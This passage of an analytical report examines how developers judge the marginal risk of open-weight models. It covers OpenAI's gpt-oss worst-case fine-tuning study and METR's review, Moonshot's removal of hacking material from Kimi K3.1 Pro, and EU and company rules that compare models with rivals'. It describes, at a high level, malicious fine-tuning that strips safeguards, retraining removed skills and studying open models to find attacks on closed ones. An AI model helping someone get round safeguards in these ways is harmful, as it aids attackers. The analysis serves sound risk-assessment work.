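The most obvious flaw in the comparison is that OpenAI gave its own model extra training and web search but tested the three open-weight rivals without either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they could not fine-tune every comparison model. But the flaw strengthens their conclusion, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it is. If an unmodified rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, a modified one would probably do at least as well.

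The unequal treatment cannot explain the result on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss scored 23.0% before the extra training and without web search, and DeepSeek scored 18.4% under similar conditions. Wallace and colleagues found this lead significant too. Their general statement that some other open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level is true for most of the tests but not this one.

TroubleshootingBench is an awkward exception because it was new and its procedures were unpublished, whereas ProtocolQA uses published ones. The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed that some open-weight models look weaker on tasks their developers could not have trained on. But the tacit knowledge questions were also unpublished, and Kimi K2 nearly matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss on them. Four tests are too few to tell whether contamination made the rivals look stronger than they were.

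Most of the tests also used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. They measure skill at steps that OpenAI considers bottlenecks, such as finding out why an experiment failed, so they are safer to run and few models refuse them. But two models that are equally good at correcting ordinary procedures may not be equally useful to someone with a harmful aim. The long-form test is closer to the real concern, and every model without working refusals scored more than three times as high on it as the human experts did. Either these models were already very helpful to such a person, or written answers are a poor measure of the ability to carry out the work.

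Models with equal scores can also differ in how easily people can run or retrain them, which Wallace and colleagues mention but did not count. Here the difference was large. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can provide. DeepSeek R1-0528 is as large as DeepSeek v3, so running it locally took hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. People could use it more cheaply through a hosting company, but the company could monitor them. gpt-oss therefore gave attackers on a small budget a private option that the rivals with similar scores did not.

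Opening a model also carries a risk that biology and cyber tests do not cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques like those it used for o3, so a trick that works on gpt-oss might also work on the company's closed models. Comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek cannot measure this risk, because attackers would probably learn less about OpenAI's products from a DeepSeek model.

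The study is strongest on the fourth of the marginal-risk framework's six steps. It also describes the attacker's resources and states its uncertainties openly. It covers existing defences and how society could respond to a more capable open model in much less detail, although Wallace and colleagues leave the final judgement of risk to a wider process that also considers threats and safeguards. Zhang wants developers to go further on the first step and specify six attributes of the attacker, including prior knowledge of the field, organisation and the time available, before they run any tests. OpenAI's description covers money and technical skill but gives little idea of how many people are involved or how long they are willing to work.

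OpenAI did not treat the small marginal risk as enough to justify release. It also argued that the model was below High, and warned that a series of releases could reach that level without any one of them making a clear jump. The first version of the paper says the results contributed to the decision to release. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, leaves out the decision and says only that the results led the researchers to believe the net new harm was "limited".

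That wording is closer to what the evidence can support. In biology, a large increase in risk is unlikely, because people could already download models that did nearly as well on most of the study's tests. But the study does not rule out a smaller increase, and the scores on laboratory procedures and the low cost of running the model both suggest there was one.

### METR's review and the undisclosed thresholds

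OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its method as outside reviewers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on laboratory mistakes and created TroubleshootingBench partly as a result.

METR made 17 of these recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considers another partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI responded at least partially to all six that METR had marked as urgent.

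The one request that METR considered only partly addressed was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Its paper describes the decision as holistic, based also on threats and safeguards.

The verdict can depend on which human score the company uses. The model card gives two expert baselines for the tacit knowledge test. Experts scored 80% when their most common answers were counted as a group, while the 80th percentile of individual experts was 63%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 75.7%, below the first baseline and above the second. Without the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed comfortably, passed narrowly or would have failed under a rule that OpenAI considered and rejected.

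METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. One outside recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test provided a safety signal that nothing else did. This decision also preserved the main test on which the models fell short of experts. TroubleshootingBench later became a second such test.

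In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI considers SecureBio's virology test substantially more informative about real biological risk than LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, partly because the virology test targets relevant practical knowledge. This is a reason to put less weight on ProtocolQA. OpenAI reports that every model scored above the human average of 40% on an earlier version of the virology test, so the models looked safer on ProtocolQA, the test Epoch AI trusts less. The results on TroubleshootingBench, where even o3 fell short of the experts, do support OpenAI's judgement, but that test used only 52 questions and 12 experts.

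Comparisons with expert baselines can also become outdated as evidence of safety. SecureBio has since reported that frontier models surpass human experts on its biology tests, so a new open model that trails the newest closed models may still score above the experts.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights. It also did not examine what might happen if someone with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker retrained the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the improved weights. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its text. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

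### Few developers run such tests

OpenAI's study had gaps, but it went further than most. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, surveyed how developers had evaluated open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. It starts from the view that existing practices mostly suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open ones, and it proposes four approaches for open-weight models, PE1 to PE4. Of the 37 model families it reviewed, only one met all four, and most met none.

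The survey measures what developers did, so it does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. But it shows a practical problem with the no-added-risk argument, which requires knowing how dangerous malicious users could make the comparison model. That model's own developer has usually not tried to find out. The new developer must then either test every rival itself, which OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do, or compare its own model's worst case with the rivals' ordinary performance.

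Fine-tuning is also only one way to change a model. Tse and colleagues list others that a worst-case test should cover, including merging a model with another one, editing its weights directly and using it to train a new model. They report that current safeguards typically fail across this range. OpenAI's study covers further training and some changes to the harness, so its estimate of the worst case could be too low. OpenAI also did not try restoring the dangerous material it had filtered out of the original training data. However, gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose training data had not been filtered in the same way. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that attackers might gain little by putting the material back.

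### Launch scores and everyday use

Even when the marginal risk is small, releasing a model needs some benefit to justify it. To show that benefit, OpenAI relied on more familiar benchmarks. It presented gpt-oss-120b as better than its closed model o3-mini and close to o4-mini. It also emphasised health, where the model nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic medical conversations, and argued that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where privacy and cost matter.

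The main launch scores came from the model's highest reasoning setting, which produces the longest reasoning before an answer. People who want faster or cheaper answers may choose a lower setting.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, low effort | gpt-oss-120b, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics), without tools | 50.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), without tools | 67.1% | 80.1% |
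| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 5.2% | 14.9% |

Other results in the model card measure problems that users are more likely to notice. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b without web search answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% wrongly, so it declined to answer only 5%. On questions about people, it answered wrongly 49.1% of the time, compared with 36.1% for o4-mini. OpenAI explains that smaller models have less world knowledge and that web search reduces such errors. SimpleQA's questions are also harder than most questions people ask. Even so, a user who expected performance close to o4-mini's would find gpt-oss less reliable on facts.

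The gap also varies by language. On a general knowledge test, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6% to o4-mini's 87.4% in French, but 62.4% to 70.8% in Yoruba. This weakens the global health argument in some of the places where a free model could be most useful. The model was also worse than o4-mini at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, which is a problem for companies that build products on it.

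The error rates matter for misuse too, because a novice who cannot recognise a false answer may waste months on it. A model that makes more things up may therefore be less dangerous than its biology scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues list hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact, among the differences between models that their comparison leaves out. OpenAI published these error rates for gpt-oss and o4-mini but not for DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, the models its argument about marginal risk depended on.

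## Kimi K3.1 Pro: reducing a capability to stay below the best open model

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models already published by other companies. Moonshot AI made a similar comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, but first it deliberately made the model worse at hacking. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro's score fell from slightly above the strongest open rival's to slightly below it. The model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced three months earlier.

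Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

### What Moonshot removed

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

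Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Despite the word "absolute", Maier reports that Moonshot measured this frontier relative to other models, namely closed models that had been public for at least three months. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes the aim as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. That would be a stricter standard, because a model can trail the closed models and still be well ahead of every model people can download.

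### The in-house test

Moonshot measured the effect on its own benchmark, xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its usual protections switched on. It has three attempts at each task to run arbitrary code on the target.

IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, reproduces Moonshot's full table of results. It gives neither the number of tasks in this test nor a margin of error, but the test would need at least 21 tasks to produce all five scores.

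| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Cutting the security material turned a 4.8-point lead over DeepSeek into a 4.7-point deficit. The released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3. Without the cuts it would have gained 57.2 points, so they prevented only about a sixth of that gain.

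If the test does have 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro is one task behind DeepSeek. The 95% margin for the difference is about 22 points either way, so the test is too small to show which model is better. This margin is calculated as for gpt-oss, assuming the two models' results are unrelated. Moonshot would need about 480 tasks for a 4.7-point difference to exceed the margin. The gain over K3 is much more certain, since it is at least 21 points even after subtracting its margin of about 26.

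Even the effect of the cuts is uncertain. The version with the cuts solved two fewer of the 21 tasks. If the two versions differed on only those two tasks, the same version would win both by chance half the time. Part of the drop could also come from remembering fewer answers rather than from having less skill, because the flaws were already public and the removed security material may have described them. Maier is right that such with-and-without comparisons are rare and worth having, but this one needs more tasks.

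Developers usually look better when their rivals score badly, but Moonshot also stood to benefit from a high DeepSeek score, which would help show that its own release added little danger. Moonshot's table has no DeepSeek scores for the other two security tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the comparison with DeepSeek depends entirely on the in-house test.

### Outside results

Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro before Moonshot released the weights and reached the opposite ranking. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, compared with 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 41% for K3. If the weights Moonshot later published match the model it was hosting at the time of the test, the release raised the highest score among open models on this index by seven points.

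K3.1 Pro narrowly passes by Moonshot's standard, which compares it with older closed models. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scores 74.7% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's V8. K3 had trailed the best US models by 44 points on the same benchmark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Moonshot had already listed among K3's rivals when it announced K3 in July.

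| Comparison model | Test | Position of K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model | Moonshot's in-house test | 47.7 points above |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open rival | Moonshot's in-house test | 4.7 points below |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open rival | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 7 points above |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model over three months old | ExploitBench | 1.8 points below |

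A developer could therefore describe the same release as a small step back or a large step forward. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the least informative about misuse, because OpenAI still controls who uses that model.

### Whether the removal lasts

Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can train it on the material that Moonshot left out. That takes more work than undoing a model's refusals, so Tse and colleagues think that filtering out such material gives longer-lasting protection than training a model to refuse.

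Published research on filtering has mostly dealt with factual knowledge, especially in biology, and hacking is harder to remove. Writing an attack requires reading unfamiliar code, running programs and working out why something failed, and good programmers need the same skills. Moonshot wanted to improve those skills, and Artificial Analysis measured a rise on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 13% for K3 to 67% for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also started from K3, which could solve a third of the in-house tasks. The cuts could limit what the new training added but could not remove what K3 had already learned.

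The missing material is also easy to replace. Security researchers publish flaws, fixes and working attacks, and a program can check whether an attack succeeded. So a user can set up practice tasks without a laboratory or expert graders.

OpenAI found that practice on 264 hacking challenges hardly improved gpt-oss, which suggests that such practice may achieve little. But gpt-oss failed mostly because it made mistakes in long tasks, and K3.1 Pro is much better at those. In Moonshot's own experiment, the version that kept the security material scored 90.5%, which directly indicates what that material can do.

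Cost is a more serious obstacle. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in the usual 16-bit format, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits. Training a model takes more memory than running it. Few criminals could afford the hardware, although a well-funded group could train the model once and publish the result.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because giving it more attempts at each task could also make up for the cuts. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a score of 81.0% in three attempts would mean a 42% chance of success on each attempt. Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the version without the cuts solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they cost far less than retraining.

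OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* judged gpt-oss by what it could do after hostile training. By that standard, 90.5% is a better guide to K3.1 Pro's danger than 81.0%, and even 90.5% may be too low, because Moonshot was not trying to maximize the model's hacking ability. A fair comparison would also require retraining DeepSeek's model.

### How small steps add up

A short formula captures the "boiling frog" dynamic that Williams and colleagues describe. Suppose developers agree that a new open model may exceed the best existing one by at most *d* points on a test of dangerous ability. If the best open model scores *B*₀ at the start, the first release can reach *B*₀ + *d*. That model becomes the baseline for the second release, which can reach *B*₀ + 2*d*. After *n* releases, the best open model can score up to

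*B*ₙ = *B*₀ + *n* × *d*

If *d* is five points and open models start at K3's 33.3%, ten releases could raise them to 83.3%, above K3.1 Pro's score. The level rises faster when more companies publish models, so the rule loosens as the field grows.

Recent open models have climbed in larger steps.

| Open-weight model | ExploitBench score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | – |
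| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 7.8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 22.2 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 20.3 points |

The total gain was 50.3 points in less than five months, more than twice the largest single step. These scores come from different testers, and the list leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the size of each step is approximate.

Even with *d* set at zero, some models stronger than the best one already available would pass, because a developer can only compare measured scores. On a 21-task test, a model that can solve 85% of such tasks will score no higher than one that can solve 75% in about a quarter of comparisons. Each stronger model that passed would raise the true level against which the next is compared. A developer with several versions of a model could also pick one that happened to score just below the rival.

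Moonshot's own limit also rises over time. If an open model has to stay behind closed models that are at least three months old, the permitted level rises as fast as closed models improve. Such a rule delays the spread of a dangerous ability by three months but does not prevent it.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

Holding back a capable model may achieve little once a rival has published one. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues this about Anthropic's Mythos models. It cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance), and concludes that nobody can now keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. On this view, defenders should focus on preparing for attacks.

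The argument applies well to K3.1 Pro if Moonshot's test is right. A criminal who could not download it could download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored slightly higher. Withholding K3.1 Pro would also deprive organisations of a useful security tool. Moonshot argues that open weights let more of them check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

But the same reasoning fails when several developers rely on it at once. Without K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the best open model in Moonshot's table would be GLM-5.3, at 57.1%. Withholding only K3.1 Pro would leave the highest open-model score unchanged, and withholding only V4.1 Flash would lower it by 4.7 points. Each company can therefore correctly say that its own restraint would have changed little, but if both had held back, the highest score would have been 28.6 points lower.

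Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and even a delay gives defenders some time. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### A fixed limit

An absolute limit would stop the baseline from moving. Developers would choose a level of dangerous ability, *L*, and publish no weights that could exceed it, whatever their rivals had released. If everyone complied, the best open model would never score above *L*, or above *B*₀ if *B*₀ was already higher. On Moonshot's test, a limit of 50% would have allowed K3 but blocked GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and both versions of K3.1 Pro.

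The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies first decide how much total risk is acceptable and use this to help set capability thresholds. OpenAI, which had warned about the effect of successive releases, applied such a threshold to gpt-oss. The Chinese government's proposed rules are also absolute in form. According to The Indian Express, draft export controls published a week before Moonshot's announcement would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The draft controls may have given Moonshot another reason to remove the hacking material.

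Choosing the limit is difficult because nobody can convert a test score into a number of attacks. The right level also depends on defences, since an attack that works on this year's software may be harmless once most users have installed the patches. The limit therefore needs regular review, and each review is an opportunity to raise it to match what rivals have already published.

A strict limit could also make models much less useful. Moonshot removed the obvious security material and the score fell by 9.5 points. To get below 50%, it would have had to lower the score by another 31 points, probably by giving up some of the general programming skill that made the model worth releasing. A limit adopted after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could not undo that release, so it would restrain the companies that accepted it while attackers kept a model that scores 85.7%.

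## The EU Code of Practice and company policies: rules that accept comparison with another model

Moonshot decided for itself which models to compare K3.1 Pro with and how large a lead to accept. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets rules for such comparisons, and several American developers' safety policies also take rivals' models into account. The EU's rule reduces outside scrutiny of a model that scores no higher than an accepted one. OpenAI's policy goes further and allows the company to weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model.

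### Who follows the Code

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act describes as having "systemic risk". It calls on developers to assess these models' risks, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, before release.

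The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind and warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

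The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that has not signed the Code must show compliance in some other way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

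### "Similarly safe or safer"

The clause compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. A model can serve as the reference for a risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
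2. The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on light benchmarks, covering both general abilities and those specific to the risk, are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's scores. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
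3. There are no known differences in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The visibility condition makes it hard to use a rival's closed model as the reference. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but it assumes this for other developers' models only if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. The clause therefore mainly suits developers updating their own models.

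Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would face another obstacle. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash after July 2025, so Moonshot could use it as a reference only if DeepSeek had put it through the full assessment and reported to the AI Office. That requirement doesn't apply to older models, even if nobody ever assessed their risks properly.

A model that qualifies gets four kinds of relief.

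| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by independent outsiders before release | Required, unless the developer cannot find qualified testers | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent testers after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
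| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still assess the model, run its own tests and send the AI Office a report justifying its use of the clause. Unlike the no-added-risk argument, which accepts a dangerous model if people can already get an equally dangerous one, the Code requires the reference model's own risks to be acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

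### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants its new model to qualify for two risks, biological weapons and cyberattacks. It runs three light tests on the new model and the reference model. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores and the largest gain within that margin, assuming the two models' results are unrelated.

| Test | Reference | New model | Difference | Margin | Largest plausible gain |
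|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (2,000 questions) | 80% | 79% | −1 point | ±2.5 | 1.5 points |
| Laboratory biology (500 questions) | 60% | 61% | +1 point | ±6.1 | 7.1 points |
| Hacking (400 tasks) | 40% | 50% | +10 points | ±6.9 | 16.9 points |

The general knowledge result meets the condition. Whether the biology result does depends on what "negligible" means. The new model's one-point lead is well within the margin of error, but, as with gpt-oss, that does not prove the models are equal. The new model could be seven points better. If the margin of error itself has to be negligible, 500 questions are too few.

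The hacking result is above the margin, so on a plain reading the model does not qualify on cyberattack risk. It could still qualify on biological weapons risk, because the clause treats each risk separately. The developer would then need outside testers for hacking but not for biology. It would still have to update the AI Office every six months if the model was among its most capable.

The developer could also argue that the ten-point gain is minor and does not materially increase the risk. This might be reasonable if the extra tasks the model solves are exercises with solutions in any textbook, but not if they are the first successful attacks on well-protected systems. The Code does not specify how large a gain can be and still count as minor, so the AI Office would have to judge the developer's explanation.

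A poor test can make the condition easier to meet. With 40 hacking tasks instead of 400, the same scores would have a margin of error of about 22 points, and the ten-point gain would fall within it. To prevent this, the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information. A developer could apply this requirement by judging the model by the largest plausible gain. If the developer accepted a gain of up to three points, the model would meet the condition only on the general knowledge test. But the Code does not prescribe this method, and a developer can argue for the looser reading.

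### How the Code treats open weights

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the models have systemic risk. The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires safeguards that suit how the developer releases the model and withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. It lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. Once a developer publishes the weights, it no longer has to protect them from theft, and publication can also satisfy the duty to give outside testers access.

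An open-weight model would rarely qualify as similarly safe to a closed one, even with identical scores. The closed model has request filters and account checks that downloaded weights lack, which is a known difference in safeguards. An earlier open-weight model would be a fairer reference, but the six-month rule would still offer little protection because the developer cannot recall released weights if the reference turns out to be unsafe.

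A separate exemption does follow the logic of marginal risk. A developer need not meet the Code's security requirements for a model whose abilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. A thief gains little by stealing such a model. The exemption applies even if the downloadable model is unsafe.

The exemption will cover more closed models as open ones improve. If Raschka's estimate of the gap is right, a closed model could fall under the exemption and lose this protection about three months after release. The Code does not specify which abilities to compare, so this could happen even if the model is still much better than any open model at hacking.

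### What the companies' policies allow

Most developers' policies depend less on benchmark numbers than the EU clause does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine company policies, but only xAI's and Magic's rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a fixed baseline for one purpose and a moving one for another. To decide whether a model has reached High capability in biology, OpenAI asks how much it would help a novice compared with the "tools available in 2021". New models on the market do not raise that baseline. The safeguards for a model above the threshold, however, can change with what rivals do. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that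 this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

A less conspicuous passage lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors OpenAI's internal safety group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply to this factor, so rivals' models could influence an ordinary release decision without a public announcement.

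OpenAI's framework also has a rule like the EU clause. If a model is below the High capability threshold, models that OpenAI derives from it ordinarily need no additional safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. Publishing a model's weights can require a new assessment.

This version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, and no replacement seems to have appeared since. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with EU and Californian rules, does not replace the older document.

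Meta applies the comparison earlier, when it decides which risks count. Its Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025) focuses on catastrophic outcomes that people could not already cause with existing tools. The highest threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own requirement that a risk be "net new".

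The word "uniquely" can be a problem when several developers reach the same ability at about the same time. If two models could each enable an attack, neither does so uniquely, even though the attack has become possible. How serious this problem is depends largely on whether Meta counts rivals' recent models as existing tools. Özcan and colleagues also point out that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

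The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a provision much like OpenAI's. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would then add little risk. It would also have to acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

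Google DeepMind made a more general reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It argued that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more careful than its least careful rival.

| Policy | Comparison | Possible consequence |
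|---|---|---|
| EU Code, July 2025 | A reference model with acceptable risks | Less outside testing and reporting |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model with weaker safeguards | Weaker safeguards, under three conditions |
| Meta, July 2025 | Existing tools | The risk may not count as new |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival past the same threshold with weaker safeguards | Weaker safeguards, with a duty to seek regulation |
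| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (since revised) | Other developers' safeguards | Google may not adopt its own in full |

### Are such clauses justified?

The best argument for the EU clause is that careful testing is expensive and good testers are scarce. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of a single risk, and it allows for the possibility that a developer finds no qualified outside testers. If a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that testers have just examined, repeating every test would take testers' time away from models that nobody understands yet. This matters more if the drafters are right that hundreds of models will soon pass the computing threshold.

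OpenAI's clause needs a different defence. If a rival published an equally dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI's filters would block many legitimate users, such as security researchers, while criminals used the rival's model. Strict rules would then penalise the careful company and prevent little harm. This is the no-added-risk argument again, and it depends on the same premise that criminals would switch models.

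Fortune (2025) reported criticism, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, of OpenAI's clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements after a rival's high-risk release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states the conditions immediately after that sentence, so the criticism is unfair if it treats the clause as unconditional.

But the conditions do not fully prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 2. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with the same rule could do the same, leaving the whole industry just above its least careful member. If the rival's model is open-weight, anyone can remove its safeguards, so almost any protection would exceed the rival's. The condition that overall risk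 must not meaningfully increase could prevent this, but only if each company counts the others' reductions as well as its own.

The EU clause is better protected against companies citing one another's models, because it requires detailed knowledge of the reference model and an acceptable level of risk. A company could still try to compare each new model with its own slightly weaker predecessor. The Code does not explicitly forbid this, but it seems to discourage it. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code counts the steps that a similarly safe model skips as missing parts of that assessment.

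The clause's main weakness is its light tests. Two models can have similar general scores but differ greatly in a dangerous ability, as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 did. The Code therefore requires tests specific to each risk, but these can only detect abilities their designers thought of. A gain can also go unnoticed if contamination has raised the reference model's score.

The third condition, that there be no *known* differences that materially increase the risk, makes this worse. Outside testers are among the people most likely to discover an unknown difference, and the clause excuses the developer from hiring them. Developers must still do open-ended testing themselves, but they have a commercial reason to hope they find nothing.

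The third condition of the EU clause covers behaviour and safeguards but sets no scores for them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability measures with safety benchmarks when judging systemic risk.

### From the NTIA's standard to a framework for open weights

The American government had considered a comparison rule for open weights before either the Code or OpenAI's clause existed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of publishing powerful models' weights. NTIA's *Background* set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal:

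1. It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and less powerful AI models.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those that people can already download.

The third condition exists because governments cannot undo a release. The NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. But it added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Companies that argue their release adds no risk tend to leave out this qualification.

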